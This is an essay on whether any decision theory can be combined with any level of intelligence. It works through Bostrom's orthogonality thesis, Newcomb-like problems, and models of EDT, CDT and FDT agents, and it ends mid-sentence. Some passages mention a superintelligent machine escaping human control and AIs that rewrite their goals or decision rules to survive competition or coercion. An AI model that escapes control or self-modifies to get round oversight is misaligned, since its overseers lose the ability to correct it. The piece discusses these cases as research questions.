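# Can any decision theory be combined with any level of intelligence?

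## The claim and the ways it could fail

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. Orthogonality for decision theories is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any such rule. It is modeled on the orthogonality thesis, a better-known claim about goals that Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Philosophers have disagreed about decision theories for more than fifty years, mostly over cases in which someone predicts the agent's choice in advance and rival theories recommend opposite options. If the orthogonality claim is true, we could not infer which option an agent would choose in these cases just from knowing that it is very intelligent. The claim could fail if some combinations of intelligence and decision theory are impossible, short-lived, or very unlikely.

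### Bostrom's thesis about goals

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. His thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a mind far above the human level might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The reasoning is that looking for good plans is the same kind of work whatever the plans are for. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have no special trouble either.

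The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated goals. A goal also has to be connected to an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal, and that takes processing power. And an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to build a superintelligent agent with a goal of one's choosing.

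The mind that wants to be stupid is the most instructive of these exceptions for decision theories. Such a mind can exist without contradiction, but it won't last. A decision theory can have the same defect if an agent that follows it would choose to replace it.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the bare word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. His example is a man imagined by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still be superb at getting what he wants.

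That reply works because the man is odd in what he wants. An agent with a strange decision theory is odd in how it gets from its wants to an act, which looks like part of means-ends reasoning itself. So the definition that defends the thesis about goals doesn't defend the parallel thesis about decision theories.

### What "intelligence" has to mean

The claim would fail if intelligence includes choosing well, because a bad decision theory would then be a lack of intelligence, and no agent could combine one with the highest intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote a definition of this sort, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew from more than seventy earlier ones: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Müller and Cannon place it in the tradition of classical decision theory, where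 a rational agent maximises expected utility. On this definition, an agent's rule for choosing is already part of its intelligence.

Even so, the claim would fail only by degrees. The main rival theories agree in every environment where the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes. A theory that goes wrong only when someone is predicting the agent might lower the agent's score very little across a wide range of environments. How much a bad theory reduces intelligence then depends on how common predictors are. Bostrom also remarks, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

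If intelligence instead covers only prediction, modelling and the search for plans, and not the final choice, the claim risks being trivially true. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a joke rule, "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A brilliant forecaster that used this rule would count as a highly intelligent agent with an absurd decision theory, even though it would get almost nothing done.

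Arbital discusses a similar objection to the thesis about goals. One argument for that thesis is that the space of possible minds is so large that some of them presumably want only paperclips. But the same reasoning implies that some of them believe 2 + 2 = 5, and a sceptic can answer that such minds would be weak, hampered by other defects, or hard to specify. Arbital has a further argument about goals that doesn't carry over to arithmetic. A paperclip maximiser does science as well as anyone, because science leads to paperclips, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that believing 2 + 2 = 5 would be no handicap.

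Some decision theories would impair an agent's intelligence and others would not. Thinking involves choices, such as which experiment to run or which question deserves more computing time. An agent that always picked the alphabetically first option would make these choices that way too, and its forecasts would soon be poor, so its intelligence would not be independent of its decision rule. An agent whose rule fails only when it faces a predictor avoids this problem, because research tools such as telescopes don't predict their users' choices. The interesting cases are of this kind, where the rule leaves forecasting and planning intact.

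"Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, modelling and searching for plans, not how well the agent fares. For a rough standard of "intact", Yudkowsky suggests in the comments on the Arbital page that orthogonality should count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, with efficiency approaching 100% as systems grow more sophisticated, and thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high even if the required efficiency were only 50%. Both standards can also be applied to decision theories, and a rule might meet only one of them.

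### Can a general intelligence question its own rule?

Müller and Cannon have a different objection to the word "intelligence". They think the usual argument that AI threatens human existence uses it in two senses. The premise that a superintelligent machine would escape control requires general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue given goals without examining them. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why such a program couldn't also arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

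Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence can count as instrumental. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider anything humans can, but more intelligence makes it harder to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then it is false for the Go program that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal. He argues that reflection wouldn't usually change a machine's goal either, because an agent needs a criterion to compare two goals, and the only one it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips.

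Even if this argument succeeds as a defence of stable goals, it does not transfer to decision theories. An agent that considers replacing its decision rule uses that rule to judge which rule would best serve its present goals, and it may conclude that a different one would. Arbital illustrates the stability of goals with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees the killing. He would have no such reason to refuse a pill that left his goals alone and changed only how he chooses between options.

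One could object that an agent may discover that its rule is mistaken and go on using it, and this is coherent. Philosophers have long argued over whether a person can know what is right and feel no pull towards it, and Bostrom frames his thesis so that it doesn't depend on the answer. But if the rule itself ranks replacing it above keeping it, an agent with the means to replace it will do so, with no need for moral insight.

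Häggström describes a stronger AI that gives a paperclip maximiser an ultimatum. If the maximiser switches its goal to preserving ecosystems, it will receive 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and then destroy every paperclip in reach. The maximiser gives in and changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. In a footnote, Häggström says that the example works for agents that follow either of the two classical decision theories, but seemingly not for one that follows functional decision theory. He adds that knowing which theory corresponds to true rationality may turn out to be crucial.

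Some writers doubt that an agent can be divided into separate parts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a good reason to doubt that animals divide neatly into parts, but a weaker reason to think that no designed system could keep its forecasting separate from its choosing. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the doubt to agents in general. It shows that different pairs of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. If an agent doubles the weight it gives to certain states of the world and halves the value it puts on outcomes in those states, it will choose exactly as before. Behaviour can also leave the decision rule ambiguous. A person who turns down a sure $1,000 because a predictor is watching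 might be following an unusual rule, or might be following an ordinary one while believing that choices change the past. To know which decision theory an agent has, one needs to look at how it computes its choice as well as what it does.

### The rules themselves

The theories at issue mostly share a skeleton. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the expected utility of an act *a*, after observations *x*, is

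$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=\sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\;U(o_j)$$

where the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, *U* gives the value of each to the agent, and the term with the hooked arrow is the probability that an outcome would come about in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. The agent takes the act with the highest total. All the disagreement is about the hooked arrow: what should an agent hold fixed, and what should it let vary, when it imagines doing something?

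Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of news. The agent asks what it would expect if it learned that it had done *a*:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a)$$

*V* is the value of the outcome, *P* is the agent's probability distribution, and "argmax" picks the act that maximizes the quantity after it. Anything correlated with the act shifts along with it, whether or not the act is the cause.

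Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Besides *P*, the agent has a graph *G* of what causes what:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the act to *a*, recomputes everything downstream of the act in the causal graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the act and some earlier event have a common cause, *do* removes the correlation between them.

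Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the surgery and moves it to another place:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a))$$

When the agent imagines setting the output of its own decision procedure, it also imagines changes in everything that depends on that output, including another person's accurate model of the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, yet it would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. The formula refers to itself, but this is harmless because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

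FDT is incomplete. Its graph has to show what would change if a mathematical function had a different output from the one it has, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know of no general method for constructing such a graph. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the subject. It bears on orthogonality because an agent can hardly combine great intelligence with a rule that nobody has finished writing down. FDT does give definite answers once someone supplies the graph.

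Updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses among policies rather than single acts. A policy specifies what to do after every possible observation. The agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, even if the act it prescribes now looks like a plain loss. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, though the difference between choosing policies and choosing acts does not matter in the cases they work through. FDT and UDT are both logical decision theories (LDT).

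### Newcomb's problem and the twin

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent may take two boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses. Problems like this, where something outside the agent is correlated with its choice but not caused by it, are called Newcomb-like.

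The EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence that the box is full, so its expected payoff from one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, apparently by mistake, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation under FDT.) The agent treats two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty, which gives an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It therefore takes one box, provided it initially gave each act a nonzero probability. An agent already certain that it will two-box gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so it can't condition on one-boxing.

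The CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in box B. The probability *p* that box B is full is therefore the same whether the agent takes only box B or both boxes, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so box B is usually empty and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

The FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. The prediction also depends on that output, so the probability that the box is full changes with it, and the calculation gives the same result as EDT's. UDT gives the same answer because the agent learns nothing before it chooses, so choosing the best policy is the same as choosing the best act.

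| Rule | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

The predictor doesn't need to be 99% accurate for this. One-boxing wins the comparison whenever the probability that she is right is above 0.5005, so a modest ability to read people would be enough.

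EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where a hypothetical lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Agents using some refinements of EDT smoke, but they also two-box in Newcomb's problem. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so changing the output of an agent's decision procedure would not change whether the agent has the lesion.

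In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. There is no predictor, but both know that they reason in the same way.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

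A CDT agent notices that, whatever her twin does, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. Her twin notices the same thing, so both defect and get $1,000 each. EDT and FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same.

Defenders of CDT accept this arithmetic. Their usual reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to James Joyce, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They say the CDT agent did as well as she could with the boxes in front of her and isn't to blame if others get millions for reasoning badly. One can rig a problem in favour of any rule. For example, if a predictor enriched only people who choose the alphabetically first option, that rule would look excellent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this predictor would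 be rewarding a way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself, since a causal decision theorist can say that a rational agent is unable to predictably take one box.

The dispute also bears on whether a decision theory is more like a goal or more like a belief. This matters for orthogonality because goals are the best candidates for varying freely, while intelligent agents tend to correct false beliefs. Joyce described the theories as agreeing about value and differing over the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts, which sounds like belief. Yet an EDT agent and a CDT agent can agree on every probability in Newcomb's problem, and on the whole causal story, and still choose differently. Neither has made a forecasting error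 that better data would expose, so they can't settle the disagreement with evidence, which is how intelligent agents ordinarily correct beliefs. Whether reflection alone could settle it is disputed.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that any decision theory can be combined with any level of intelligence can be read in at least three ways, which differ in strength. On the possibility reading, an agent with any level of intelligence and any decision theory could exist. On the stability reading, such an agent would also keep its theory if it could change it. On the tendency reading, greater intelligence does not make any theory more likely than the others.

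Bostrom's thesis is a claim about what is possible. So is the version that Stuart Armstrong defends in *General Purpose Intelligence* when he discusses the space of all algorithms. He claims that for any goal system, there is a theoretically implementable algorithm of extremely high intelligence that has it, however impractical that algorithm may be. For decision theories, the most direct argument would be to describe a powerful learner and fit it with different decision rules.

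Arbital's strong form of the thesis about goals comes closer to the stability reading. It adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, or have "weird defects of reflectivity". If agents with some goal had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing it, that would count against this form of the thesis. By the same standard, an agent that keeps its decision theory only because its designers forbade it to look at its own code would give little support to the stability reading, though it would satisfy the possibility reading.

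People easily slip from claims about what is possible to claims about what tends to happen. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes this, and its author ran two polls with tiny samples. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis about goals to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility, though the author admits that a comment probably swayed the result. The confusion is also easy to find in print. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) glosses the thesis as saying that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, which could be read either way. It then explains more cautiously that being very capable does not guarantee that a system has any particular goal. Bostrom himself would reject the tendency reading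 for goals, because he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values.

Stability implies possibility, since an agent has to exist before it can keep a decision theory. Neither implies the tendency reading, because evolution or training might still produce only one kind of agent even if every decision theory were perfectly stable. But if a theory is unstable and intelligent agents can generally rewrite themselves, fewer intelligent agents will have it, which counts against the tendency reading. *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes a similar argument about preferences. Agents of low intelligence can't carry out the computations that expected utility requires, while highly intelligent agents come under pressure from traders who could exploit any incoherence. Preferences should therefore move towards the expected-utility form as intelligence rises. The essay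 concludes that intelligence and values do not vary independently, and that some pairings may not even be possible.

### In which environments?

Each reading also leaves the agent's environment unspecified. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a thesis that holds in any environment from one that holds, for each pairing, in at least one environment. They call these strong and weak orthogonality, but Arbital uses the same terms for something else. Their counterexamples concern agents that change their goals so that others will trust or fear them. An AI might give itself a real aversion to breaking promises because nobody would otherwise believe its promises. It has reason to do this only if it expects a better result by its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly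 see what its goals are.

Miller and colleagues describe three situations. An AI far more powerful than anything around it can keep whatever goals it likes. An AI that faces a few powerful peers will probably adjust its goals somewhat. In a world so competitive that doing slightly worse than its rivals is fatal, an AI will abandon nearly all of its original goals for ones that help it survive. They add that a desire to become rational should be common among intelligent agents, except where others would treat a rational agent worse or where the agent's goals include being irrational. They say the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory is relevant, but decline to discuss it.

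The environment matters even more for decision theories than for goals. Where an act is correlated only with its own effects, EDT, CDT and FDT give identical answers, so an agent's behavior would not reveal which of the three it held. If the same world contains a good predictor, the theories give different answers, and the payoffs differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars. So a pairing that is trivially possible in an empty universe may be ruinous in one with other agents. Requiring a decision theory to work in some environment is a very weak test, but requiring it to work in every environment is so strict that perhaps no theory passes, since a predictor could penalize agents for holding any given theory.

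### Exploitation, poor results and instability

There are three ways to put pressure on a pairing, and they bear on different readings.

An agent is exploitable if someone who knows its rule can take its resources through offers that it willingly accepts. The classic example is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Exploitation does not refute the possibility reading, because a highly intelligent agent with exploitable preferences is still highly intelligent. It may never lose anything if it is the only trader in its world. But exploitation does count against the claim that the pairing can persist in every environment, because steadily losing resources is fatal in the competitive world of Miller and colleagues. It also counts against the tendency reading if exploited agents disappear, or notice their losses and stop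 them.

An agent can do poorly by its own goals without anyone exploiting it. When two CDT agents defect against each other, each gets $1,000, whereas two FDT agents would get $1,000,000 each, and nobody profits from the difference. The agent has to be compared with one that has the same goals, faces the same problem, and differs only in its rule. Yudkowsky and Soares measure performance by the utility an agent would get on average if it faced the dilemma repeatedly. By that measure, the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem gets about $11,000 and the FDT agent about $990,000. A causal decision theorist will object that this measure gives an agent credit for what the predictor did earlier. The objection has some weight if the question is which agent is rational, but much less if the question is which agents will be around and well-off later, as it is on the tendency reading. Poor results don't count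 against the possibility reading unless one goes back to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A single bad result also shows little, because one can easily rig a problem against any rule. The range of problems in which a rule does badly and how often agents meet them matter more.

Reflective instability is the possible failure closest to Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it, even when given the power to rewrite its own rule or build a successor with a different one. Whether a theory is stable in this sense bears directly on the stability reading, and on the tendency reading to the extent that intelligent agents have that power and use it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors later would stop using CDT for those future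 problems if she could, though not for any already under way. They take this as a mark against CDT as a theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept the result but hold that being inconsistent over time is not irrational. They may be right about rationality, but a CDT agent who has rewritten herself no longer follows CDT, and that is enough to count against the claim on the stability reading.

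## A universal learner fitted with different decision rules

The strongest case for the possibility reading is that the decision rule is a replaceable part of a system that predicts and plans. This adapts an argument that defenders of the orthogonality thesis make about goals.

### The construction argument

A planner needs to know what would happen if it followed a given policy, and which policies score well on a given measure. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that these are "pure is-questions", meaning questions of fact that a system can answer without settling what is good. If a system can work out which policies would produce many paperclips, an engineer can make it act on the answers and get an agent that pursues paperclips.

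In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong uses the example of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the act with the highest expected reward. Any measurable goal can supply the reward. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's resources that has some goal and tries to design a physically possible machine to pursue it. If the agent succeeds, the machine can exist even though the agent can't. Someone who denies the thesis for a particular goal must say that this agent would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years to try would fail too.

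The same argument applies to decision rules if we hold the agent's beliefs and goals fixed. Suppose a system can work out which act scores highest by EDT's formula and which by CDT's. An engineer can make it an EDT agent or a CDT agent by choosing which answer determines its actions. Both agents use the same forecasting and search.

Working out what a decision rule recommends shouldn't be an obstacle. Causal decision theorists routinely calculate what an evidentialist would do in Newcomb's problem, usually to criticise that choice. But this only works for fully specified rules, so the argument applies to FDT only in problems where someone supplies its graph by hand.

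Connecting an answer to actions is less straightforward for decision rules than for goals. Arbital phrases the planner's question in two ways, as how many paperclips would result "if I pursued a policy" and as how many will result "conditional on" an action. An evidentialist will insist on the second wording, and a causal decision theorist will read the first as a question about effects. The argument about goals works on either reading, because the goal can vary on both. For decision rules, the reading itself has to vary. Both readings pose factual questions, so a machine could act on either answer.

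Arbital's orthogonality thesis also excludes goals that require a particular way of thinking, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips. A decision rule constrains how an agent thinks, so orthogonality for decision theories isn't a special case of the thesis about goals.

Armstrong's argument about a designer is harder to extend to decision rules, because an agent with a reason to pass on its goal may have no reason to pass on its decision rule. A scenario from one of Armstrong's footnotes could fix this. In it, a truthful and powerful being offers a society great rewards for designing an algorithm with a certain goal, and promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm. The being could make the same offer for an algorithm with a certain decision rule. It is hard to believe that engineers who could build a brilliant CDT agent could not build a brilliant EDT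 agent on these terms, though this is an appeal to plausibility and not a proof.

### One model and three rules

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) carries out the swap mathematically. Most AI research treats the agent as separate from its environment, which can respond only to the agent's actions. This paper puts the agent inside the environment. A hidden state *s* contains facts about the agent that the agent can't observe, such as whether it has a parasite or what a predictor has concluded about it. This state can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. The agent has a probabilistic model *μ* of this whole setup, including its own future acts.

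At each step the agent does *a*, observes *e* and gets utility *u(e)*, until a fixed lifetime runs out. If *h* is the history so far, the value of doing *a* and then following policy *π* is

$$V^{\pi}(h,a)=\sum_{e} p(e)\,\big[\,u(e)+V^{\pi}(h,a,e)\,\big]$$

The agent works backwards from the end of its life, so that it only makes plans it will still want to carry out when the time comes. The rules differ in the probability *p(e)* that they give to the next observation:

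$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad & p(e)=\mu(e \mid h,\,a)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad & p(e)=\mu(e \mid h,\,a,\,\pi_{\text{later}})\\
\text{causal:}\quad & p(e)=\mu(e \mid h,\,do(a))
\end{aligned}$$

The action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence. The policy-evidential agent also treats everything it plans to do later as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The causal agent has only one version, because an agent that treats its future acts as interventions learns nothing from them about its next observation.

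Everitt and colleagues then write out how the action-evidential and causal agents use the hidden state:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mu(e \mid h,a)&=\sum_s \mu(s \mid h,a)\;\mu(e \mid s,h,a)\\
\mu(e \mid h,do(a))&=\sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\;\mu(e \mid s,h,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The two agents differ only in their beliefs about the hidden state *s*. Both learn about *s* from their past acts, but only the evidential agent also updates on the act it is considering. They share the model *μ* and the planning method, so neither forecasts better than the other.

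All three rules give different recommendations in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time, and healthy agents 20% of the time. Petting has a utility of 1 and illness a utility of −10. In the simplest version, the agent sees a kitten and only has to decide whether to pet it. Under EDT, the expected utility is −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, because petting is evidence of infection. Under CDT, the values are −4 and −5, so a CDT agent pets the kitten.

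In the sequential version, the agent can first see a doctor, which lowers its payoff by 4 but removes the parasite. If it doesn't go, it will certainly meet a kitten if healthy, but has only a 20% chance if infected. Everitt and colleagues give the evidential figures below but leave out the causal calculation, which comes to −4.4 using their numbers.

| Rule | Value of seeing the doctor | Value of the best plan without the doctor | Choice |
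|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4 | −4.4 (pet any kitten) | see the doctor |
| Action-evidential | −4 | −4.3 (pet no kitten) | see the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −4 | −3.5 (pet no kitten) | stay away |

The causal agent expects to lose 5 from a 50% chance of illness and to gain 0.6 from a 60% chance of a kitten to pet. The action-evidential agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it will fall ill without meeting a kitten. Refusing a kitten would be evidence that it is healthy, but it doesn't take that evidence into account until a kitten arrives. The policy-evidential agent does so from the start. Because it plans to refuse kittens, it puts the chance of falling ill without meeting one at only 32%, and it saves the doctor's fee.

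The policy-evidential result partly depends on an oddity in the model. When no kitten appears, the agent still has to act, though nothing is at stake, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. If the model made the planned act nearly certain there, the same plan would be worth about −5.1, which is worse than seeing the doctor. So a policy-evidential agent's decision can depend on what it believes about its own choices in situations where nothing is at stake.

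Everitt and colleagues also wrote code for all three agents and ran it on five problems, including Newcomb's, where each agent made its theory's usual choice. So the possibility reading is true of these rules for small problems with a known model.

Unlike the evidential agents, the causal agent needs a causal model as well as forecasts. The decision rules can still be swapped if the shared system supplies both. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one doesn't change the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. The evidential agents behave exactly as before, but the causal agent now behaves like the action-evidential one. Two causal agents could therefore agree on every forecast of what they will see and do, and still choose differently. Someone has to decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues say that a general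 principle for this is an open question.

### Measuring the intelligence of the two agents

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Writing *ν* for an environment and *π* for an agent's way of acting, it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

*V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which never exceeds 1. *K(ν)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which acts have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

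The formula takes no account of how an agent works inside. The environments in it also respond only to the history of acts and observations. An agent's choice in such an environment tells it nothing about its surroundings that the history hasn't already told it, as long as the agent correctly believes that nothing else connects the two. The belief about the hidden state is then the same with or without the act as evidence:

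$$\mu(s \mid h,a)=\mu(s \mid h)$$

With this equality, the action-evidential and causal formulas become the same, so two agents with the same model and the same way of breaking ties will take the same actions and get the same score. Everitt and colleagues note that the policy-evidential agent may still disagree with the others, even when there is only one hidden state, because its expected later acts can be evidence about its next observation.

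The Legg–Hutter measure gives CDT and action-evidential EDT equal intelligence, but only because it leaves out the problems on which they disagree. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) adds environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do, and leaves the formula otherwise almost unchanged. In one of its examples, an agent always does *a*. A second agent does the same, except that it would do *b* if it had already done *b*, which never happens. The two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can simulate each agent in that impossible situation and give a reward of 1 if it would do *a* and 0 if it would do *b*.

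Newcomb's problem fits the extended framework. The environment simulates the agent's choice, fills the box or leaves it empty, and then lets the agent choose. With a perfect simulation, and payoffs divided by $1,001,000 to keep them below 1, a one-boxer gets about 0.999 and a two-boxer about 0.001. Alexander and colleagues say that one-boxing is clearly the best strategy in this version of the problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent that understand the problem would therefore get different rewards, so this environment can make their overall scores differ.

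That doesn't establish which agent would score higher overall. Another environment, about equally simple to describe, could simulate each agent in Newcomb's problem and reward only the two-boxers. The total score depends on each environment's weight, which depends on the reference machine used to measure program length. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of this machine as "highly nontrivial". To prove that two agents with identical ordinary behaviour can have different extended scores, Alexander and colleagues choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, and they call that machine unreasonable.

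Their experiments show that the added environments are hard for existing learning programs. In one of them, a button appears on 25% of turns, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On every other turn, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, then subtracts 1 if it would push and adds 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps, so skill at ordinary tasks evidently doesn't guarantee success in these environments.

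### Limits of the construction

Everitt and colleagues give their agents an accurate model at the start, so the agents plan but don't have to learn. AIXI learns, but it isn't computable, which causes the most trouble in cases where decision theories disagree, such as problems with predictors. A predictor that simulated AIXI exactly would also be uncomputable, and AIXI only considers computable environments, though it could still face a predictor that used rougher methods. The hidden-state model avoids this difficulty by having the agent treat all its possible acts as uncertain, even though its policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's model therefore doesn't match reality. They also say that their agents ignore the logical connection between two copies of the same program, which FDT uses.

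Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital page, objects that the possibility of unbounded agents doesn't show anything about efficient ones. The page answers, for goals, that nobody has a reason to expect efficient versions to exist for some goals and not for others. There may be such a reason for decision rules. Many learning programs estimate the reward that follows each act and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that such a learner can't settle on a policy unless each act in it is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. One-boxing fails this test. A predictor that responds to the agent's policy fills the box if it expects one-boxing, and taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more. Bell and colleagues also found environments where the learner normally never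 settles on any policy.

This is a serious obstacle to getting any desired rule through that kind of training, but a designer can still program a different rule directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working program for small Newcomb-like problems. The program plans by worst-case expected reward instead of just learning a value for each act.

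Training can also leave it unclear whose rule an agent follows. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score set by an overseer, who bases it on the expected utility of the agent's act. The agent uses one decision theory to pursue the score, and the overseer uses another to calculate it. Either theory may describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. An engineer who replaced only the agent's own rule might therefore see no change in its behaviour.

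None of these agents examines its own decision rule, so the construction doesn't support the stability reading. Arbital acknowledges a similar gap for goals, since the simplest formulas describe agents that can't modify themselves and so leave open whether reflection would undermine the thesis. It then cites later work on agents that can reflect and still keep their preferences. But an agent with stable preferences may still want a different decision rule. Even the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues, which can't rewrite itself, will pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that penalises it for two-boxing.

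## Agents whose preferences break the expected-utility axioms

EDT, CDT and FDT differ in the probabilities they assign to an act's possible outcomes, but all three then multiply each probability by a utility and add up the results. An agent could also depart from this second step, either because its preferences don't fit any utility function or because it combines probabilities and utilities in some other way. Many writers on AI expect high intelligence to remove such departures, because a clever trader could exploit them to drain the agent's resources.

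A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. An agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

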